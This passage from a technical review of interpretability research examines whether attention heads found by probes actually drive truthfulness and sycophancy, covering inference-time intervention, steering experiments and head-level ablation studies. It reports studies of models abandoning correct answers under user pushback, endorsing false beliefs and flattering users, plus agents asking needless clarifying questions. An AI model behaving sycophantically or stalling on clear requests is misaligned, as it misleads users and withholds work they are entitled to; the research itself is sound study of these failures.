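The claim that certain attention heads carry truthfulness goes back to inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. They noticed that LLaMA-7B often gave false answers even though its activations contained information about which answer was true. On TruthfulQA, they report a 40% gap between a probe's accuracy in classifying answers and how often the model gave true ones. This comparison favours the probe, which would score 50% by guessing. ITI finds the heads where truth is easiest to decode and pushes their outputs towards "true" while the model generates its answer.

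"Truth" here means avoiding the kinds of misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, with 817 questions in 38 categories such as superstitions, stereotypes and conspiracies. Li and colleagues stress that the word means more than this.

### Pushing 48 heads towards the truth

The method starts from the probes described in the section on head scores. Li and colleagues trained these probes on 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs and kept the K = 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. The most accurate probe, at 83.3%, was for the 18th head of layer 14.

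For each selected head, they averaged its output over true answers and over false answers. The direction from the false average to the true one, scaled to length one, is u_h. They also measured σ_h, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along u_h. At every token the model generates, ITI then shifts the head's output along this direction, so the stream after the attention layer becomes

x′ = x + Σ_h W_O,h · (x_h + α σ_h u_h)

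where x is the stream before the layer, x_h is the short output vector of head h, W_O,h is that head's block of the output matrix, and α sets the strength. For heads outside the top 48, the added term is zero.

If σ_h is 0.2, for example, a strength of α = 15 moves the head's output by 3 units. Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15 by trying many combinations on a tenth of the questions, and had no theoretical argument for either value. A head's output would practically never shift fifteen standard deviations along u_h without intervention, so the experiment shows how the model responds to an extreme signal.

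The added term is also the same for every prompt. Over a whole layer, it is one constant vector, α Σ_h W_O,h σ_h u_h, which Li and colleagues could store in the layer's bias. The edit therefore only adds a fixed offset to some layers and gives the model no new mechanism for detecting a false answer and correcting it.

### Truer answers, at a price

A model that answered "I have no comment" to everything would count as perfectly truthful. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, improved from 32.5% to 65.1% on this measure, and Vicuna, another fine-tuned version, improved from 51.5% to 74.0%. Vicuna's share of true answers rose even more, from 55.6% to 88.6%, so its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Both models also became worse at predicting ordinary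 web text, especially Vicuna, whose loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36.

On the original LLaMA-7B, the much simpler method of putting examples in the prompt did better than ITI. When each method could use 5% of the questions, prompting reached 49.5% and ITI reached 43.5%. Combining the two gave 51.4%.

The judge of truthfulness was a fine-tuned language model, and some of its decisions were odd. For example, it accepted "Winters in London and New York are similar", although the reference answer describes New York's winter as colder and snowier. When Li and colleagues checked LLaMA-7B's answers by hand, they found that the judge slightly overestimated their truthfulness.

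The answers also suggest that the shift fixes some kinds of error more easily than others. Of 22 answers about superstitions, 8 changed from false to true and none changed from true to false. Of 17 about the weather, 5 became true, 1 became false and 10 remained false. An answer about a superstition can be true just by denying it, but a weather question usually requires a fact, and a constant offset can't supply a fact that the model lacks.

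Li and colleagues compared several shifts on LLaMA-7B, each at its best strength, to find out which parts of the method matter. All figures except α and the loss are percentages.

| What they shifted | α | True and informative | True | Multiple choice | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | n/a | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 2.16 |
| Selected heads, random direction | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 25.8 | 2.19 |
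| Selected heads, probe direction | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 27.0 | 2.21 |
| Selected heads, mean difference | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 28.8 | 2.41 |
| All heads, mean difference | 5 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 28.3 | 2.19 |
| Separate dimensions from any head, mean difference | 15 | 39.2 | 55.3 | 28.7 | 4.01 |

The random direction did almost nothing, even at 20 standard deviations, so the gain doesn't come from just disturbing these heads. The direction a classifier found to best separate true from false answers steered the model much less than the difference between the heads' average outputs for true and false answers. The two directions differ when a head's outputs vary more along some dimensions than others, because the classifier then tilts its boundary to avoid unrelated variation. Li and colleagues conclude that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text.

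### Would other heads have done as well?

Shifting every head gave 35.4%, compared with 42.3% for the selected heads. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that selecting heads matters, but their appendix gives a standard deviation of 0.0495 for the 42.3% over five runs. This is almost certainly a fraction, meaning about 5 percentage points, because changing the result on just one of the 817 questions moves the score by 0.12 points. If so, the 7-point lead is suggestive but not overwhelming. On multiple choice, the lead was only half a point, about one standard deviation.

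Even if the lead is real, it is weak evidence for localization. At heads where a probe does no better than guessing, the difference between the two averages is mostly noise, so shifting all heads adds noise at hundreds of them. The comparison shows that the method works better where its estimate of the direction is good, but the other heads may still contribute to truthful answers.

The result from the probe on all heads together is also ambiguous. Its accuracy of 84.4% is barely above that of the best single head, which suggests that many heads carry the same information and that it has no unique location. But the probe had 131,072 inputs and only about 4,700 training examples, so it may have missed information that it would have found with more data.

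Li and colleagues tested random directions but not random heads. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) ran this control on Alpaca, comparing the 16 heads with the best probes to 16 random sets of 16 heads. They gave each head its own mean-difference shift. They attribute the number 16 to the original study, but that study used 48. The selected heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and shifting random heads often had no noticeable effect.

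That looks like good evidence for truthful heads, but Wang and Veitch suspected a confound. The same activations determine both which heads ITI selects and how it shifts them, so a poorly probed head may fail only because it gets a poor shift. They therefore trained the edits instead of calculating them from averages. For a chosen set of heads S, the edit adds

(a · o) · Σ_{h in S} W_O,h b_h

to the stream, where o contains the outputs of all heads in the layer, and a and b_h are learned vectors. Training adjusts them so that the model gives a true answer more probability relative to a false one.

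Trained edits to the selected heads worked about as well as training the output matrices of every layer. Trained edits to the same random sets of heads that had failed before often did too. Wang and Veitch then edited one random head at a time. Of 24 heads, 5 matched the result of training every layer, and none of these 5 had high probe accuracy. The heads with high probe accuracy kept a slight advantage only on multiple choice.

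However, the edits in this experiment are not fully local. They are applied through the chosen heads, but their strength, a · o, depends on every head in the layer. The effect of an edit at a random head could therefore depend on information about truth in a neighbouring head's output, even if the random head carries no such information.

In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) avoided this problem by training constant offsets. They changed 3% of the heads in each model. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA.

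| Model | No change | Original ITI | Trained offsets, random heads | Trained offsets, ITI's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 | 29.7 | 55.2 | 56.7 |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4 | 33.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1 | 32.7 | 54.3 | 56.5 |

Random heads achieved 94% of the gain in Gemma, 63% in Llama 2-7B and 92% in Llama 2-13B. The choice of heads therefore mattered in Llama 2-7B but made very little difference in the other two models, although Yin and colleagues averaged over only two random seeds. They also tested a rival method that shifts one whole layer instead of selected heads, and it beat ITI in all three models, with scores between 38.5 and 46.8.

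The heads that ITI selects are thus a good place to apply a crude shift, but they are not the only place where truthful answers can be controlled. These experiments also don't show that the selected heads are necessary for truthful answers, since none of the experiments ablated them.

### Does the effect carry over?

Li and colleagues applied the shifts they had derived from TruthfulQA to three other benchmarks without adjusting anything. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. For the first two, the model only had to rank the right answer above one plausible false answer written by GPT-4. Guessing would score 50%, so accuracy on Natural Questions rose from slightly below chance to slightly above it.

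The transfer was weaker in a newer model. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues, 2024) applied ITI to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Accuracy on MMLU rose by less than 0.1 points, and accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, fell from 41.2% to 40.3%. Accuracy on a third benchmark, OpenBookQA, rose from 27.3% to 30.5%. Together with the decline in Gemma-7B, these results suggest that how well the original recipe works depends a good deal on the model.

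Their own variant replaces each linear probe with a small neural network that has one hidden layer, and it averages over several tokens at the end of an answer (four for the probes and six for the shifts) instead of using only the last token. On TruthfulQA, multiple-choice accuracy was 33.5% without intervention, 36.4% with ITI and 50.2% with the new variant. Going back to linear probes reduced this to 43.0%, and going back to a single token reduced it to 40.8%. The new variant also improved scores on all three other benchmarks, by 1.8 to 6.6 points.

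The new probe affects only the choice of heads, since the shifts still come from averages. If nothing else changed between the two versions, the 7-point difference is evidence that this choice matters for crude shifts. Yet the new probes improved accuracy most in the first six layers, and Hoscilowicz and colleagues conclude from this that truthful knowledge is spread much more widely across heads than linear probes suggest. The two findings are compatible, since many heads may contain some information about truth while only a few respond well to a given shift. But a more powerful probe also picks up superficial differences between true and false answers more easily, and those differences are most likely to dominate in early layers.

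Related models may share their truthful heads. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) uses scores from Vicuna-7B to pick heads in LLaVA-1.5, an image-and-text model built on Vicuna.

### Is there one property for a head to carry?

Many of TruthfulQA's true answers deny the premise of the question, for example that nothing in particular happens if you smash a mirror. A probe could therefore do well partly by detecting denial. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that this kind of confusion occurs. They trained probes on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

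A probe's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. From layer 4 onward, the probes had almost perfect AUROC on plain statements. Between layers 4 and 10, however, their AUROC on negated statements was close to zero, which means they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. These probes had learned a mixture of truth and sentence form. A single direction began to separate true from false for both kinds of statement only in the middle layers.

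This matters for ITI because Li and colleagues found truth most decodable in early to middle layers, with the best head in layer 14 of 32. They used a different model, so the same confusion doesn't necessarily affect their heads. But accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA answers can't rule it out, because those answers have the same style as the training answers.

The direction also depends on the task and the prompt. A probe trained on counting statements about two cities scored 0.57 on similar statements about five, whereas a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. For simple facts, adding "Is the following correct?" before the statement made the truth direction in some layers almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Li and colleagues calculated their directions from bare question-answer pairs, then applied them after a prompt that told the model to research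 each answer carefully. Poulis and colleagues did not test ITI, but their result suggests this mismatch could weaken the shift.

A model may have a general representation of truth even when probes transfer poorly between datasets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but failed almost completely (AUROC of about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user, a case discussed in the section on lying and sycophancy. A single probe trained on all the datasets performed well on every one of them, so a general direction must exist, even if a probe trained on one dataset doesn't find it.

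Ying and colleagues found both general and domain-specific directions in one model. They trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this several times. The directions they removed worked across domains. They then did the same within each domain and found further directions that classified that domain accurately but did little better than chance on the others.

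Comparing the angle between two probe directions isn't a reliable way to tell whether they represent the same thing. Ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variance in how well probes transferred. A weighted version explained 98%:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This gives little weight to dimensions along which the activations hardly vary, where two probes can differ without changing how they classify the activations. Two heads whose truth directions look unrelated might therefore carry the same signal.

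The general direction worked poorly for steering. Ying and colleagues added directions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the change in the log-probability gap between right and wrong answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07, and both effects are small. The specific directions mostly strengthened answers to which the model already gave a higher probability, and rarely corrected wrong ones. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may just be a combination of specific ones, useful to a probe but not to the model itself.

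Other experiments found several directions that control answers equally well. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge simple statements with "Yes" or "No", then trained sets of up to five mutually perpendicular directions to flip the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, random mixtures of all five flipped every answer. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, mixtures of two directions flipped every answer, but mixtures of five flipped only 27%. However, "Yes" always meant "true", so some of the directions might control agreement instead of truth. Swapping the meanings of "Yes" and "No" would test this.

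*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint on smaller models, also finds that one direction is often not enough. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single truth axis did nearly as well as a full linear probe on well-known facts, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.99. On a mixture of TruthfulQA and another set of facts, the axis fell to 0.64 while the probe reached 0.84. Vicidomini is an independent researcher, and the model is tiny by current standards, but the result fits the larger studies.

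These 2025 and 2026 studies all examined the residual stream, so they don't show what each head contributes. But their results suggest that a head that ranks first on TruthfulQA might carry a general truth signal, a signal specific to common misconceptions, or a tendency to deny the premise of a question. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could rank the heads separately on each of Ying and colleagues' kinds of truth, with negated statements included, and see which heads stay near the top of every list. They could then ablate those heads and measure how the model's answers change in each domain.

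## Does a head that a probe can read also drive behaviour?

Inference-time intervention picks heads by probe accuracy, in the hope that the heads where truth is easiest to read are also good places to intervene. But probe accuracy depends only on a head's output, while the head's effect on behaviour also depends on what later layers do with that output. Ranking heads by probe accuracy can therefore give a very different order from ranking them by their effect on behaviour.

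### Two heads whose ranks reverse

Suppose that heads R and T each write along a single direction at the last token of the prompt. On average, a head writes Δ units more when the statement is false than when it is true, and its output scatters around both averages in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best cut-off lies halfway between the averages. Each extra unit raises the logit for a correction by g. Then

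probe accuracy = Φ(Δ / 2σ)

causal effect = g · Δ

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the causal effect is the head's average contribution to the gap in that logit between false and true statements.

| | Head R | Head T |
|---|---|---|
| Difference Δ | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Scatter σ | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Response g | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Probe accuracy | Φ(2) ≈ 98% | Φ(0.5) ≈ 69% |
| Causal effect, in logits | 0.2 | 2.0 |

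Head R has much higher probe accuracy than head T, but T has ten times the effect on behaviour. A probe on a head's output can't measure g, because g describes how the later layers respond to that output. The scatter σ lowers only the probe's accuracy. For example, T's output might vary with the formality of the prompt, which makes its signal harder to read without reducing its average effect.

If g is zero, R is like head C in the invented model. This could easily happen in a real network, because once an early layer has written a signal that a statement is false into the residual stream, any later head that attends to that position may copy some of the signal, whether or not anything uses the copy.

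T could also matter without being decodable at all. It might write its signal at the word "Sydney", for a later head to fetch, in which case a probe at the last token would score 50%. Or it might write the same vector on every prompt. Suppose a correction needs 2 units along some direction, other heads supply 1.5 units on false statements and none on true ones, and T always supplies 1. Deleting T stops every correction, although T's output says nothing about whether the statement is false. (Mean ablation would miss this too.)

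Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a small image model that counts shapes and found mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the output. In the middle layers, they copied the activation at one object's position from a two-object image into a one-object image, and the model's count changed from 1 to 2, although linear probes recovered the total poorly from such positions. In the final layers, probes at these positions were over 90% accurate, but copying the activations no longer changed the count. The experiments copied activations at whole token positions rather than from individual heads, and copying an activation transfers everything in it, including information that a linear probe can't extract.

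### Probe rankings against interventions

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, ranked attention heads by probe accuracy and by effect on behaviour, then compared the rankings. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write Python code and paired secure answers with answers that contained one of five kinds of security flaw. They trained a probe on each head to tell the two apart. They then zeroed heads one at a time and measured the change in the model's preference for the secure code. For every kind of flaw, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of zeroing a head was at most 0.072 in absolute value. The head with the largest effect for each flaw ranked between 65th and 250th by probe accuracy.

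They zeroed only the 256 heads with the highest probe accuracy, out of 1,024. This narrows the range of accuracies, which tends to weaken a correlation, so the two rankings might agree somewhat better over all heads. But the experiment would have missed any important head with a low probe accuracy.

Yan and Yao also steered the model by adding the average activation difference between secure and flawed code to selected heads. Steering heads chosen by probe accuracy reduced the rate of flawed code by 14.6 percentage points less, on average, than steering heads chosen by the effect of zeroing them. Steering the probe-selected heads even worked slightly less well than shifting a whole layer.

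Another problem is that many heads tie for the highest probe accuracy when the probe's task is too easy. *RealControlBench* (2026) applied inference-time intervention to simple instructions, such as writing in lowercase or ending with a fixed phrase. Depending on the instruction, between 643 and 745 heads had perfect probe accuracy. The method needs only 48, so the selection depended on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. For the fixed ending, 650 heads had perfect accuracy, but steering never produced the phrase.

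Shifting the wrong heads can also do harm. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, used inference-time intervention to push models towards correct answers in mathematics. Steering the heads with the best probes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 40.8% to 23.6%, and Qwen3-4B's from 53.8% to 30.6%. They proposed a different score:

score_h = t · (W_O,h σ_h u_h)

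The part in brackets is the change to the residual stream when head h's output moves one standard deviation along its correctness direction u_h. Moving along the vector t raises the logits of tokens that tend to begin correct answers. A head scores highly only if its shift would directly change the next token in the desired way.

Steering the top heads by this score raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by an average of 16 points across three models. The prompt included an instruction to answer briefly without explanation, but the steered models tended to begin with "To", as correct answers often did, and work the problem out in a few lines. Steering these heads is therefore a good way to elicit written working, but the heads may not be where the model determines whether an answer is correct. The score also excludes any effect that passes through later heads and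 MLPs.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found that steering heads chosen for how well they separate two classes of examples worked no better than steering random heads. That result is harder to interpret because neither of the two directions the paper tested consistently helped, even when reversed, and if steering doesn't work anywhere, the choice of heads can't make much difference.

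### Why a successful shift does not identify its heads

Inference-time intervention made several models more truthful by shifting the outputs of heads with accurate probes. This does not show that these heads normally produce truthful answers, because the shift only adds a constant vector, b = α Σ_h W_O,h σ_h u_h, summed over the selected heads, to a layer's output. Li and colleagues published a Llama 2 model with these vectors stored in its biases and the weights of every head unchanged.

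Shifting different heads can produce the same b. For example, in a stream with two dimensions, one unit of output from head 1 might add (1, 0), one unit from head 2 (0, 1), and one unit from head 3 (3, 1). Shifting head 1 by 3 units and head 2 by 1 unit then gives b = (3, 1), and so does shifting head 3 by 1 unit. Everything after this layer is identical in the two cases, so no test of the model's behaviour could show which heads the experimenter had shifted. In a real model, one head can't write every vector in the stream, so not every head could replace the selected ones. But the bias, which doesn't belong to any head, can hold any vector, so it could always supply b.

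The experiment therefore shows only that later layers respond to b, as any successful steering would. Because b does not depend on the selected heads' own outputs, the shift might work just as well even if those heads normally had no influence on truthfulness. An experimenter could test this by replacing the selected heads' outputs with their averages, leaving b in place, and checking whether the improvement remains.

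Defenders of probe-based selection can reasonably reply that the vector b is not arbitrary, because W_O,h u_h points along the average difference between what the head writes to the stream for true answers and for false ones. Shifting the same heads in random directions did almost nothing, and shifting only the selected heads worked better than shifting all heads. Because training fitted the later layers to what earlier heads write, layers that respond to an exaggerated version of a head's signal probably also respond to the signal at its normal size.

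This is a sensible reason to put such heads on a shortlist, but it depends on the response being roughly proportional over a very wide range. Li and colleagues used shifts of 15 to 20 standard deviations. Their best head had a probe accuracy of 83.3%. If its outputs follow bell curves of equal width, the averages for true and false answers lie at most about 1.4 standard deviations apart, so the shift is more than ten times as large as the natural difference. A later component with a threshold could respond to the large shift but not to the natural difference. Even if it responds to both, other heads may supply most of the signal in ordinary use.

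### Does the model use what the probe uses?

A probe that reads the whole residual stream combines many signals, and the model may use only some of them. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told the model to answer incorrectly, then had it judge factual statements "True" or "False". They took an existing probe for truth and used a sparse autoencoder to split the stream at layer 20 into 16,384 features, each with its own direction.

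One ranking ordered the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's weights. The other used the gradient, which measures how fast the gap between the logits for "True" and "False" would change if a feature became slightly more active. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. This overlap is well above chance but still small.

Then they removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

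| Removed from the stream | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Features near the top of both rankings | 13% (16 features) to 27% (54 features) |
| Features near the top of the probe ranking only | 6% |
| Random features | 1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flipped answers weren't gibberish. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output far more than removing the shared ones, but changed the model's answers less. The gap in flipped answers narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features.

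The probe was a good guide to causal features once their activity was taken into account, a result more favourable to probes than the paper's title suggests. Tiwari and colleagues trained a mask to find the features that contribute most to the probe's output, given how strongly each feature fires. The mask received no information about the model's answers. Removing its top 16 features flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the probe's entire direction (18.1%). Removing the 16 features that best matched the probe's weights flipped only 6.1%, and removing the top features by gradient flipped 5.4%.

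The flips also didn't make the model more honest. In one test with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers one model, one layer and one task, and it didn't measure how much each head contributed to the effect. It suggests that a score that includes the size of the signal should screen heads better than probe accuracy alone.

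### A stress test for head roles

Suppose a head passes both kinds of test, because removing it damages a task and a probe can read the task from its output. It may still not carry the instruction to do that task. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, put such heads through four tests:

1. **Necessity.** Zeroing the head harms one kind of task more than the others.
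2. **Decodability.** A simple classifier can tell from the head's output which task the prompt requests.
3. **Reversal.** After zeroing the head, restoring its original output repairs the damage on the same prompt.
4. **Transfer.** Copying the head's output into a prompt that requests a different operation makes the model perform the original operation.

The models were 7- to 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral. The tasks were arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with a set of factual questions as a control. Of the 18 combinations of model and task, 13 had a group of five heads that passed the necessity test cleanly. Classifiers on groups of five heads identified the kind of task with 76% to 93% accuracy.

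The table shows representative heads that passed the first two tests. Transfer is the change in the log-probability of the answer that the copied operation would give.

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired by restoring the prompt tokens | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | layer 0, head 0 | 82% | +1.209, but +1.338 in the control |
| Llama, digits | layer 0, head 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
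| Llama, comparisons | layer 8, head 11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | layer 25, head 12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | layer 8, head 1 | 95% | no more than in the controls |
| Qwen, arithmetic | layer 23, head 12 | 2% | not applicable |

The last head matters mainly while the model produces its answer, so its output on the prompt contains little to transfer. None of the other heads transferred an operation cleanly.

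The Qwen head for clock times came closest to a false positive. When Quirke copied its output from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them, the answer that addition would give became more probable. But the probability of that answer rose even more in the control, where the copied output came from another subtraction prompt. The patch had therefore moved general context between prompts rather than the operation, which is unsurprising for a head in the first layer.

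It is less clear how much the failures prove. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computational task. To check that his method could detect a state that does transfer, he added a known task vector to Qwen's stream. This raised its success from 27% to 80% on a prompt with no explicit instruction, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The transfer tests on heads also had to overcome an explicit request, so some may have failed because the rest of the prompt overrode the transferred state.

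A head can fail a transfer test and still help to drive the behaviour. If a task needs two heads together, for example, copying the output of either one alone may do nothing. But a head that fails can't be a switch that selects the operation by itself. Anyone who claims that a single head determines whether a model refuses or complies is claiming such a switch, and should show transfer against a control.

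### Finding a behaviour and editing it

Even a causal method of localization may not show where to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of a sentence (such as "Paris"), restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how far the right answer recovers. They then used an editing method called ROME to replace the fact with a false one by changing the weights of a single MLP layer.

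Localization by tracing barely helped predict how well edits to GPT-J would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits the model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Those figures are somewhat less striking than they look, because ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and reinforcing one. The layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most consistently when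 the edit had to restore a fact from the same noisy input that tracing uses.

One suggested explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. An edit to a different layer can override what the original layers contribute. As with the constant vector in inference-time intervention, a successful change shows where the model can be controlled, which may not be where the behaviour normally comes from.

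Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, found a similar problem with AI agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, an agent told to ship the draft addressed to Sam might ask which draft, even though the workspace contains only one for Sam. The researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model would ask and another to detect whether the request was really ambiguous. Both probes were very accurate, but only one probe's direction had much effect on behaviour.

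Moving the stream along the "will ask" direction at a single layer turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions, depending on the model. This required moving well past the average for cases in which the model acted. Moving only to that average changed 12% to 20% of cases in four models and 75% in the fifth. Random directions changed none at the same layer, but they were tested only at the milder strength, where they barely moved the stream. The "ambiguous" direction removed at most 1 of 74 questions in one model and none of 76 in another. Four of the five models apparently asked even though they represented the request as clear.

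Zavattari and colleagues then tried to make the correction permanent by fine-tuning either a band of layers around the effective site or all layers. The localized edit was reliably better only in Qwen2.5-3B, where training all layers suppressed too many necessary questions. In Gemma-2-2B, the localized edit made the model stop asking questions altogether, even on 100 ambiguous requests, while training all layers worked well. Localized edits also failed in two other models, and in Phi-4 they met the criteria in only one of three runs.

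The researchers wrote down two rules for predicting where the localized edit would do better, one based on the angle between two directions and the other on the depth of the effective layer. Both rules failed on new models. The study covered only five models, so a better rule may still exist, but for now a confirmed causal site is not a reliable guide to where to fine-tune. Both this study and the one on facts worked with layers, and nobody has shown that choosing individual heads makes the problem easier.

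### When to screen with a probe

A decodable signal is enough to detect a trait, for example to flag answers that the model represents as false, if the signal holds up on new data. For claims about what drives behaviour, probe accuracy can still help shorten the list of heads to test, and it takes little compute. It is a reasonable screen when the scores are well spread out, the true and false examples don't differ in an obvious but irrelevant way, and the probe reads the token position where the model is likely to use the signal.

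The shortlist should be long. In Yan and Yao's study, a cut-off at 48 heads would have missed the most important head for all five kinds of flaw. Their better set of heads also came from the top 256 by probe accuracy, so their successful method was a broad probe screen followed by an ablation test. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also uses a long shortlist. It ranks all 384 heads of Pythia-410M by how much their projection onto a chosen direction differs between conditions, intervenes on the top half one at a time, then builds a group of heads and evaluates it on separate data.

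For large models, a score based on the output can narrow the list further. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) chose half of a model's heads by their direct contribution to the relevant logits. Steering this half worked much better than steering a random half, and steering the random half made the model's output collapse about 17 times as often. A gradient-based score, which includes effects through later layers, did about as well. Direct contributions take less compute to calculate, but a head that detects a harmful request early in the model may contribute very little directly, so the gradient score is the safer choice for dispositions.

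The next step should be to replace the remaining heads' outputs with their outputs on matched prompts where the trait is absent, first singly and then as a group, with new prompts and matched random groups of heads as controls. If this weakens the trait much more than replacing the outputs of the random groups does, the heads help to produce it. Effects measured by intervention can be quite stable across prompts. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, the effects of ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had a rank correlation of 0.974 between two sets of prompts.

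## Which heads carry sycophancy and persona traits?

Sycophancy covers several behaviours, and a head that matters for one of them need not matter for the others. The studies below deal with four:

- Dropping a correct answer. A model correctly answers that the T-Rex lived closer in time to humans than to the Stegosaurus. The user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model changes its answer.
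- Endorsing a false belief. The user claims that the Nile flows into Lake Victoria, and the model corrects this. The user insists, and the model accepts the claim.
- Agreeing with an opinion. The user calls modern art the greatest form of art. The model first takes a neutral position, then adopts the user's view when the user objects.
- Flattery. The model praises users or their work more than they deserve.

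*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of sycophancy at the level of heads, measured apologizing separately from changing an answer. When users wrongly challenged Llama-2-13B Chat, it admitted a mistake on 99.92% of questions but changed a right answer to a wrong one on only 81.11%.

### From tuning heads to steering them

Chen and colleagues used path patching to search for sycophancy heads in Llama 2 and Mistral models. They ran a prompt in which the user doubts the model's answer, and replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt in which the user agrees ("I do think that is true, are you sure?"). They scored each head by the change in the logit of "Apologies" relative to that of "Yes". About 4% of heads had a noteworthy effect. Mean-ablating more and more of these heads cut the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%.

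They then fine-tuned only the heads they had found, a method they call pinpoint tuning. It reduced sycophancy about as well as ordinary fine-tuning, or better, and did less damage to arithmetic and coding ability.

The ablation is good evidence that these heads are necessary for apologizing in response to this kind of challenge. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is weaker evidence of where the behaviour is located, because tuning any small set of heads might preserve the model's other abilities.

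In later work, some researchers steer heads while the model runs, without training the model itself. Others question whether sycophancy is one behaviour with one set of heads.

### Steering heads, MLPs and the residual stream

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied only the first form, in which a model abandons a correct answer. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B the questions in TruthfulQA and challenged every answer. Gemma stayed correct on 31% of questions and went from correct to incorrect on 21%, so its sycophancy rate, the share of correct first answers it abandoned, was about 40%.

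In Gemma, the best linear probe for distinguishing sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream (layer 15), and the best on an MLP reached 97.3% (around layer 10). Among the attention heads, only a small group, mostly in the middle layers, had high probe accuracy. A probe on a head could beat the residual-stream probe by at most 0.4 percentage points, so these results give little support to the statement in the paper's abstract that the signal is most separable in the attention heads. The number of heads with a strong signal also depends partly on the probe, since small neural networks found one in more heads than linear probes did.

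Steering produced a clearer difference between the sites. Genadi and colleagues shifted activations along the probe's direction, away from sycophancy. The table gives the sycophancy rate and the accuracy of the second answer, both in percent.

| Intervention | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, accuracy | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 42.6 | 51.7 | 37.2 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 48.1 | 37.5 | 48.2 |
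| Heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 53.6 | 25.0 | 49.3 |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 39.0 |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 39.8 |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2 | 46.9 | 44.2 | 39.0 |

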